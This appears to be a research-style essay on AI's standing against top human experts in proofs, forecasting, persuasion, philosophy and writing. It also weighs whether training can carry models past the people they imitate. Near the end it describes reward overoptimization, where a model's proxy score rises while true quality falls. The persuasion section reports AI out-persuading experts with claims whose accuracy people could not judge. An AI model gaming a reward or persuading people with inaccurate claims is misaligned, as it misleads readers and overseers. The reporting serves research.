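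A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to say what an AI system discovered. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, Reuters reported. *The New York Times* then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. Much of the achievement in finding a new enzyme system is noticing that it exists, and if the group's account is right, people had already noticed this one.

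The accusation resembles the one over Navier–Stokes, but it affects the claim about AI more. A theorem needs a complete proof, so somebody had to find the missing step even if the strategy came from elsewhere. But a biologist who tells a model about an unpublished enzyme may have given it most of the discovery. To settle the matter, independent researchers would need the full record of what Claude received and when. A better test would be to give a model only published data and check whether it finds something a laboratory can confirm.

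### What AI has matched

AI now matches the best mathematicians at proving theorems that people have already stated. A formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis alone would put a mathematician among the best alive, and AI systems have produced other major results within the same few months. They still fail on most open problems they are given, as every mathematician does. Human guidance mattered in the two most famous cases, so it is harder to tell how much AI could do alone. Most of the October papers came from one prompt, which reduces that doubt somewhat.

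AI doesn't yet explain its proofs as well as good mathematicians do. Experts who believe the Navier–Stokes proof is correct say it teaches them little, and Aaronson expects people to need years to reconstruct the ideas in the Riemann proof. Journals would have returned some of the October papers within a day if an ordinary professional had submitted them. Poor explanation may be easier to fix than AI's other weaknesses, since a model can rewrite a correct proof many times without finding it again.

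There isn't enough evidence to say that AI matches leading mathematicians at choosing questions or building theories. In other sciences, the evidence suggests that AI is a skilled collaborator that can do much of the technical work, while people still decide what to study and whether the results are good. The clearest sign of a change would be human mathematicians adopting a concept that a model introduced and using it to solve their own problems. That could take years, even if the concept is already somewhere in Alpöge's 17 million lines.

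## Essays, philosophy and judgement

Mathematicians can accept a proof that hardly anyone understands if a program has checked it, but no program can check an essay in this way. A good essay is persuasive, accurate and original, but an essay can have one of these qualities without the others. A speech in favour of a bad policy may be persuasive but wrong, and a careful summary of the research on rent control may be accurate but contain no new ideas. Researchers have tested AI thoroughly on persuasion and fairly well on accuracy, at least in forecasts, but they have hardly tested its originality outside mathematics.

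### The blogging puzzle

In March 2025, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had run a blog written by language models from 2019 to 2023, posted *when will LLMs become human-level bloggers?* on LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AI to advance quickly. The post starts from forecasts like Amodei's that AI would be writing extremely good novels by about 2027. Blogging is much easier than writing such novels, because posts are short, many good bloggers are amateurs, and a post only has to be interesting in some modest way. Models have also trained on far more online discussion than anyone could read. Yet almost nobody chose to read AI-written posts, and LessWrong's moderators usually removed them.

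None of the obvious explanations satisfied nostalgebraist. The models had plenty of examples. Longer reasoning might help, but practice on mathematics and code wouldn't obviously teach a model what is worth blogging about. If chatbot training was to blame, developers would have to train a different kind of character, and they had made almost no progress on that. nostalgebraist also rejected the hope that automated AI researchers would fix the problem, because researchers that clever should already be able to write a good blog post.

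One commenter replied that a good post depends on finding something out. A person who picks up a strange rock and describes it may write a good post without much reasoning, whereas a model had nothing to report. The commenter saw no reason in principle why AI couldn't go and look for things, at least online, and agents now do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Lack of access is therefore no longer a good explanation. But somebody gave that agent its question, while a blogger has to notice what is worth writing about.

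Another reply was that many readers stop as soon as they recognize AI text. Now that anyone can get a competent explanation from a chatbot, some of them may also want blogs to offer something a chatbot doesn't. One commenter often preferred a model's answers to LessWrong's summaries. People do read a great deal of AI writing, but mostly in answer to their own questions.

Rejecting a text because of its origin can make sense even for a reader who cares only about quality. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued this in July 2026, and Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) presents his argument and other philosophers' replies. Nobody has time to check everything, so readers look for evidence that a text deserves their attention. Schwitzgebel counts expert human authorship as such evidence. Dale Miller replied that authorship no longer matters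 much once a leading journal has published a text, because publication there is such strong evidence.

Who is right depends on how reliable the referees are. Suppose that 10% of human submissions are good but only 1% of AI submissions are, and that referees accept 80% of good papers and 5% of bad ones. The chance that an accepted paper is good is then

human: 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%

AI: 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495) ≈ 14%.

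If the referees accepted only 0.1% of bad papers, the figures would be 99% and 89%, and authorship would matter much less. The numbers are invented, but they show that Schwitzgebel's argument assumes AI philosophy is worse on average. He says so himself: "Human experts think differently and better than LLMs." Because the argument starts from that assumption, it isn't evidence that AI philosophy is bad, though it can justify a policy for journals today.

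The puzzle remained in mid-2026. The Effective Altruism Forum, another discussion site, now scans every post for AI writing and labels it. Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, call fully AI-written text "overwhelmingly likely" to be low in quality or off-topic. A LessWrong moderator, commenting on *New LessWrong editor (also, an update to our LLM policy)*, objects that writers implicitly vouch that every statement in a post is worth the reader's time, and nobody has done this for a model's sentences.

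But moderators only see what people submit, and someone who can't tell a good essay from a dull one will post whatever the model produces. The forum's policy also predates GPT-6 Astra. For the newest models, we have little evidence beyond opinions such as that of TheZvi, who still rated AI writing as very poor in late November. So the puzzle probably remains, although a blind test of essays by the newest models could change that.

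### Gooen's case for AI intellectuals

Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for forecasting and decision analysis, argues that existing AI technology is good enough to build "AI intellectuals", systems that analyse broad strategic questions. The analysts his community trusts most, such as the bloggers Scott Alexander and Gwern, work mainly from public information, which a machine could also use. They stand out for their careful investigation, which he thinks software can copy.

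Gooen accepts that strategic advice is harder to verify than a proof, but he thinks it can still be tested, through forecasts and consistency checks. Suppose an analyst gives a 40% chance that a government will raise a tax, a 70% chance of recession if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She is committed to an overall chance of

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40,

or 40%. If she says 25% elsewhere, she has contradicted herself. A program could run thousands of these checks on an AI system, while few famous human intellectuals would agree to even one. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, since an analyst can be wrong about everything without ever contradicting herself.

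The point about public information isn't enough to support Gooen's argument, because it doesn't show that Scott Alexander's method is easy to copy. Millions of people have access to the same information, and very few of them write as well about it. Gooen and nostalgebraist are also mostly discussing different qualities, since Gooen wants reliable advice and nostalgebraist wants interesting posts. A system could therefore give excellent strategic advice and still write dull blog posts.

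### Forecasting

Forecasts are the easiest part of judgement to score, because events show who was right. In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting site, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

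100 × ln(probability from the bots / probability from the professionals),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, they had averaged −20.03. If the professionals had put 70% on the true outcome, the older score would mean that the bots put 57% on it, and the newer score 69%.

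The professionals still won narrowly, but the difference between the two teams was not statistically significant. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and bots, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Metaculus's forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Luck matters in a single tournament, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best.

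The third comparison is more disputed. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from them in July. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute itself concedes that the old baseline is a weakness and planned a new round for the autumn.

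Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters can see the market price. An AI system can therefore score well by copying that price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August had beaten the price. Those forecasters included the best AI system and the superforecasters' median. On these questions, then, neither people nor AI systems have been shown to have better judgement than a program that repeats the price.

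Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who doubt that superintelligence is near, predicted that AI would never clearly outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Events are partly random, and they think people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. So far, AI has caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly passing them, which fits the prediction. Even if they are right, AI could still match the best humans before 2060 without passing them.

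AI may have caught up without having particularly good judgement. In Telling the Future, a writer who works with the forecasting company Preseen says he thinks AI's judgement is still generally worse than people's. But he now thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of research they don't have time for. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take him a week.

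Research helps less when a question has few precedents. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI forecasters how likely a treaty was between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He campaigns for such a treaty and didn't give up hope, partly because he thought the question was too unlike those these systems had been tested on. He admitted that this was awkward in an essay about people who wouldn't trust AI forecasts enough.

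Strategic advice also depends on conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI was significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The institute's experts still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Gooen's AI intellectual would need conditional forecasting more than the skill the tournaments measure. Forecasters also answer questions that someone else has chosen, but choosing the questions is much of an essayist's skill.

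### Persuasion

The evidence that AI has passed strong human performers is clearest in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a non-political chat.

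| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

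The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Coaching had raised the debaters' claims by 1.6, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The debaters matched the slowed AI with fewer than half as many claims, so each of their claims may have been more persuasive.

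The tie matters more than the win for essays, because an essayist can spend a year on 5,000 words. The result is still impressive against debaters of this standard. But these debaters train to speak in front of judges, not to exchange messages with strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better.

The persuasiveness of an AI's arguments was a poor guide to their accuracy. Across the groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

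In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving an average of 21 pence more is only very mildly against people's interests, so the result weakens their prediction without refuting it.

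Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations after four and a half months. The best essays can change how readers think for decades, and a test of 14-minute chats provides little evidence of whether AI can write one.

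### AI-written philosophy

Philosophy is a harder test of originality, because a philosopher is expected to defend a new position or find a new objection to an old one. The best-known experiment predates today's models. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, a leading philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett ten questions, on subjects such as the self, free will and God, and collected four answers to each from the model. They discarded answers that were too short, and two more for other reasons, but did not select answers for quality.

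Participants had to pick Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, according to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023). If an expert either recognizes the real answer or guesses at random, the share recognized, r, follows from

r + (1 − r)/5 = 0.51,

which gives about 39%. On this simple model, the experts were guessing on about six questions in ten. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts. Ordinary participants, who had to say which answer came from a real philosopher, did little better than chance.

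Schwitzgebel and colleagues used this as an indirect measure of quality, but Dennett had spent decades publishing his views on these subjects, so the model could sound like him by repeating them. His answers were also only 40 to 122 words long, enough to state a position but not to defend it against a good objection. The experiment showed in 2023 that a model could imitate a great philosopher for a paragraph, but it didn't test whether a model could come up with ideas Dennett hadn't had.

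By 2026 philosophers were dealing with AI-written papers. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees to collect suspicious passages and write to the editor, but not to use a detector, because detectors may be inaccurate and using one raises confidentiality concerns. Some good AI-assisted philosophy may already be in print without readers knowing. A commenter at Daily Nous cites a study in which only 76 of 75,000 academic journal papers disclosed any use of AI. The lack of a celebrated philosophy paper by AI is therefore weaker evidence against AI's philosophical ability than it would be if authors always disclosed their use of AI.

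In the same discussion, the philosopher Eric Steinhart thought that AIs weren't producing many deep new insights, and were mainly good at combining old ideas and working through steps to improve old results. He was writing about mathematics, and within months AI had produced original mathematical results that are hard to describe this way. AI has produced no comparable result in philosophy. Philosophy also has no proof checker like Lean to confirm an argument, and philosophers disagree about whether most of their famous problems have been solved, so an AI could make a real advance without anyone agreeing that it had.

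One proposed test avoids this difficulty by comparing ideas directly. In *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, three judges with philosophical training each rank an original AI idea against three summarized from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a standard reference work. The AI passes if at least two judges don't put it last. This is too easy. If the judges ranked the ideas at random, each would place the AI's above last three times in four, and it would pass with a probability of

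3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ ≈ 84%.

The organizer also picks the most promising AI ideas, so a pass would partly reflect human taste.

A more serious test, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition*, is under way. It accepted essays on any philosophical topic until the end of October 2026, as long as AI had generated most of the text. Entrants also had to explain how they produced each essay, which should help to show how much of the thinking was their own. The judges include David Chalmers, John Hawthorne and Hilary Greaves, leading philosophers who are well placed to recognize an original argument.

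The results are due at the end of January 2027. Because the judges know that every entry is mostly AI-generated, any prejudice against AI writing could lower their opinion of all the essays. They also have no human entries for comparison, so the winner could be the best AI essay so far and still fall well short of what the judges themselves would publish.

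## Whether a model can exceed the people it learned from

The experiment with Daniel Dennett's writing left open whether a model can go beyond the people it imitates. In an idealized form of pretraining, a model trained to reproduce human text can be no better than the people who wrote it, and this is a common argument that models can't exceed people. Models can get past this limit by averaging out people's errors, combining what different people know, or learning from results instead of text. None of these methods suits every kind of intellectual work.

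### The imitation argument

Pretraining minimizes the average penalty for the model's predictions, which is called the loss:

L(q) = −Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ h(y|x) ln q(y|x).

Here x is the text so far, p(x) is how often it occurs in the training data, and y is a possible next token. The share of human writers who continue x with y is h(y|x), and the probability the model gives to y after x is q(y|x).

The loss has two parts. One measures how much human writers differ from one another, which the model can't change. The other measures the gap between the model's distribution, q, and the human one, h, and falls to zero only when the two are identical. A perfect predictor therefore reproduces the human proportions, including the share of mediocre writing. If 90 writers in 100 follow "her heart" with "pounded" and 10 choose something better, the model writes "pounded" nine times in ten.

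Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn this into a proof. They assume a group of k experts, each equally likely to have answered any given question. If s₁ to sₖ are the experts' average scores, the perfect predictor's average score is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k,

and an average can't be higher than its highest member. A model that learned from three essayists who score 4, 5 and 9 out of 10 would score 6.

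The proof leaves out clues about who is writing. If the preceding pages are clearly by the essayist who scores 9, a perfect predictor continues as she would and also scores 9. Perfect imitation could therefore match the best human writers, which is all the question about 2060 requires. But no real model predicts perfectly, and training does little to correct errors on the best writers because they wrote so little of the data. If they wrote one token in 100,000, a full point of extra loss on each of their tokens would raise the average loss by only 0.00001. Fine-tuning on a single author removes this imbalance, but even a prolific novelist leaves only a few million words to learn from.

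### Averaging out errors

A developer doesn't have to let a model write in human proportions. The usual alternative is to lower a setting called the temperature, τ, which changes the probabilities to

q(y|x)^(1/τ) / Σ_z q(z|x)^(1/τ),

where the sum in the denominator covers every possible next token z. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. Near zero, the model always picks the likeliest token, which amounts to a majority vote among the people it learned from.

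Such a vote can beat every voter. Suppose that 25 experts answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are, which has a probability of

Σ C(25, j) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4²⁵⁻ʲ ≈ 0.85, for j from 13 to 25,

where C(25, j) is the number of ways to choose j experts out of 25. A model that gives each answer as often as the experts do is right 60% of the time. One that always gives the commonest answer is right 85% of the time.

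Zhang, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the effect in chess. They trained small models to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess, without telling them the rules or showing them the board. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two played at a level of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions in each game, where the lower temperature kept the model from copying a player's blunder.

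The third model didn't play better than the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Games with higher rating limits also had less varied moves in common positions, so there was less disagreement for a vote to settle. Averaging helped least where the players were best, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reach top human level that way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

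Votes also fail when people make the same mistakes. Suppose the 25 experts share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 30% of the questions. On the rest, each is right 86% of the time, so each expert's overall score is still 60%. The majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding a million more experts with the same misconception wouldn't help. In 1950 most geologists rejected the idea that continents move. A model trained on their writing would have given the same wrong answer, and training it on more of their writing would only have made that answer more likely.

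Averaging writers' choices can make prose worse even when none of the choices is wrong. Suppose that 20 good novelists often describe rain. Each uses the plain verb "fell" 30% of the time and otherwise uses a favourite verb that none of the others uses. In their combined work, "fell" makes up 30% of the verbs and each favourite makes up 3.5%. A model trained on that work and run at a low temperature writes "fell" every time, although each novelist usually avoids it. Choosing the most common option works when there is one right answer and the errors are scattered, but in style the good choices are often scattered too, so this method discards them and leaves bland prose.

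### Combining what different people know

A model can also exceed each of its sources by knowing what all of them know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on text written by simulated experts, each of whom knew a small part of an invented world of people, places and facts.

In one experiment, the facts fell into 5,000 areas, and each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. The model's answers were almost all correct when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can't beat both unless, on the whole, the expert who is better on a topic has also written more about it. This condition probably holds for many subjects. For example, lawyers write most of the text about contract law. It is likely to fail where amateurs write more than specialists do.

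A harder experiment tested the model on facts that no single expert knew. One expert might know who founded a company, and another where that founder was born, but neither would know where the company's founder was born. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing a common birthplace, got 20% of these questions right. The model got 34% right, and more than 60% when it first wrote down the intermediate step, such as the founder's name.

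Combining knowledge may be one reason AI has done so well in mathematics. Few people know two distant fields well enough to connect them, as the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture did. But combination can only produce what follows from things people already know, and Abreu and colleagues say their account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Fiction poses a different problem, because a novel doesn't follow from one novelist's ear for dialogue and another's gift for plot in the way that a third fact can follow from two others.

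### Success within k attempts

Reinforcement learning with a verifier replaces the imitation target. The model now tries to maximize

J = average of r(x, y) over its own outputs y,

where r is 1 if the verifier accepts output y as a solution to problem x, and 0 if it doesn't. Human text doesn't appear in this formula, so the model isn't limited to copying people, any more than AlphaZero was.

Language models have a harder search problem than AlphaZero did, because there are far more possible proofs than legal chess moves. If every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt gets the same score, so training has no basis for reinforcing one over another. The model has to succeed at least once by itself before reinforcement learning can make success more likely. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this training adds new ability or only makes the model more likely to produce solutions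 it could already find.

The dispute took its present form with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. An invented case with two problems shows how training can improve one measure and damage the other:

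| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but their base models (the same models before that training) overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Base models could also solve almost every problem that their trained versions could. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and usually found at least one sound solution from the base model.

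They concluded that current reinforcement learning finds good solutions faster but stays within what the base model can already do. Training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions did extend what the small model could do. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that, during training, models lost verified solutions to more questions than they gained.

### New ability or better odds

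Some researchers have replied that pass@k is misleading. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that standard, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a different objection in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated pass@256 is almost exactly 100%, so further practice on that problem can't raise it. That practice can still make the model's solutions more alike, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. In their training run, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable,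 but more stopped being solvable. The number of solvable problems can therefore fall even as the model gains new abilities. When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

The most striking case of a model gaining a new ability is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They wrote puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. A small model failed all 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, until the model began to solve puzzles completely, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. From then on they rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly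 to nearly 100%.

A sceptic can reply that the base model could already produce the solutions, but very rarely. Its 12,800 failures show only that its average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000. No number of failures can rule out a very small success rate, so part of the dispute is about what counts as new. But the trained model also struggled with a separate set of programming tasks that needed an unconventional approach. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, likewise found that reinforcement learning strengthened known skills but left accuracy near zero in most cases that required a new strategy.

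Controlled experiments explain some of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested a tiny model pretrained on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. It did raise pass@128 on longer problems when the reinforcement learning used problems of 11 to 14 steps, which were hard for the model, though it could solve some of them.

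In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether models that can do each part of a task can also combine the parts. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another added three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Three small models could do each operation almost perfectly but never solved the test problems that mixed them. Reinforcement learning left two models at zero. The third improved to 48% because, before training, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. When Qu first showed one of the failed models 100 worked examples of mixed problems, its success rate rose to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

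Other results on combining skills conflict. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended combinations the model had already seen in training but couldn't teach it to combine skills if it had seen none. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning created new combinations when the model had mastered the separate skills. Qu's third model suggests that either result is possible, depending on whether the model gets its first few successes by chance.

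The strongest recent evidence for the sceptics comes from *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), which compared 20 published models with the models they started from. Most of the gains from reinforcement learning came from finishing within the length limit or answering more reliably. Solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up. All the starting models had already learned to reason at length, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

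Even if training only makes a model more reliable at steps it can already perform, the model can produce results that look new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes this to how errors accumulate over a long solution. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 99%, its chance of completing a 100-step proof rises from about one in five billion to 37%, which lets it prove things that were out of reach in practice.

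Yue and colleagues compare trained models with base models, so the limit they found is also not a human limit. A base model that combines the knowledge of millions of people may already be able, on rare attempts, to do what no person has done. Yang's largest model has 32 billion parameters, and most of the other experiments used much smaller ones, so their results may not apply to the systems that proved major theorems in 2026. It isn't clear from those proofs which stage of training made them possible, but they show that systems which began by imitating people can solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve.

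### Where the ceiling holds

In writing proofs, or programs with good tests, a system isn't limited to the skill of the people it imitates, because it can make many attempts, keep those that a verifier accepts and learn from them. In practice, its progress is limited by how often it succeeds by chance, which developers can increase with partial credit, worked examples or more computing power.

A model can be much more accurate about facts than the people it learned from, but only up to a limit. Translators' slips and essayists' wrong dates mostly differ from one writer to the next, so combining many sources can remove them. A mistake that every source shares will remain until events or an experiment contradict it, and the model then has to give that evidence more weight than everything else it has read.

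The ceiling matters most for literary style and philosophical originality. Good imitation could produce a page, perhaps a book, as good as a great novelist's. But people usually admire the best novelists and philosophers partly for doing something earlier writers had not done, and a perfect imitation of Virginia Woolf in 2055 would lack that. Raising a model's sampling temperature makes it depart from what others have written, but most departures are bad. A model can get past imitation here only if a person, another model or the model itself can recognize the good ones.

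## Whether quality can be trained where it cannot be checked

A program can check whether a proof is correct because mathematicians have written down every rule a proof may use. A proof checker such as Lean doesn't have to be good at mathematics, and a brilliant proof is no harder for it to check than a dull one of the same length. Nobody has written down rules like these for judging novels, so readers have to decide whether a novel is good, which takes them hours, and they often disagree.

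Developers therefore use reward models in place of readers, and how good AI writing can become depends partly on how well those models judge.

### From paired choices to a score

Developers use a reward model's scores in two ways. They train the writing model to produce outputs with high scores, or they have it write many drafts and keep the one with the highest score. To turn thousands of people's choices between pairs of outputs into scores, they usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B, then

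P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people made as probable as possible.

Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so the reward model learns which of two stories is better, not whether either is good. If the raters compare only ordinary stories, their choices reveal little about what separates a very good story from a great one. The formula also gives each story a single score, although one reader may love it and another hate it. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 people's opinions on each example and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed.

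Reward models for fiction are not very accurate. *LitBench* (2025) trained them on Reddit votes for stories. Their ratings of new machine-written stories disagreed with people's 40% of the time. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of texts that didn't differ in grammar, factual accuracy or length. Standard models chose the text that people preferred only 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Models that reasoned before choosing were 30% more accurate.

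### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

The effect of a weak judge is easiest to see when a developer has a model write 100 drafts and keeps one. Suppose that the drafts' quality follows a normal distribution, is centred on the average writer, and varies as much as quality varies among writers. The best of 100 drafts will then lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A perfect judge would find it. If the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the draft it picks has an expected quality of

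ρ × 2.5.

With a correlation of 0.3, that is 0.75 standard deviations, which beats about 77% of writers. A one-in-a-thousand writer is at about 3.1.

| Judge's correlation with true quality | Expected quality of the draft chosen from 100 | Drafts needed to reach 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5 | about 600 |
| 0.7 | 1.75 | more than 100,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | more than 10²⁴ |

A developer can make up the difference by generating more drafts if the judge is good, but no realistic number is enough if the judge is poor. Top human level is also a higher bar than the best one in a thousand. If it means the best five of 100,000 skilled people, it starts about 3.9 standard deviations above their average, assuming skill is normally distributed.

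A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for current reward models. When quality and scores both follow normal distributions, a judge picks the better of two random drafts with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is 60% for ρ = 0.3. That matches the result in *LitBench*, although agreement with ordinary readers isn't the same as agreement with true quality.

Two of the assumptions could easily be wrong. If the drafts start one standard deviation above the average writer, every result in the middle column rises by one. If the drafts are so similar that their quality varies only half as much, the gains from choosing fall by half, to 1.25 for a perfect judge and 0.38 for the weak one. A developer who wants only one good book therefore still benefits from varied drafts.

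### When the score rises and quality falls

In this example, a weak judge wastes effort but never makes the writing worse, as it can in real training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. The large model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. As the researchers selected or trained for a higher score from a smaller model, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

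For choosing the best of n outputs, the gain in the large model's score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how hard the developer selects, and α and β depend on the size of the smaller reward model and the data it learned from. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that value. If quality peaked when choosing the best of 100 outputs, choosing the best of about 5 million would be no better than choosing at random.

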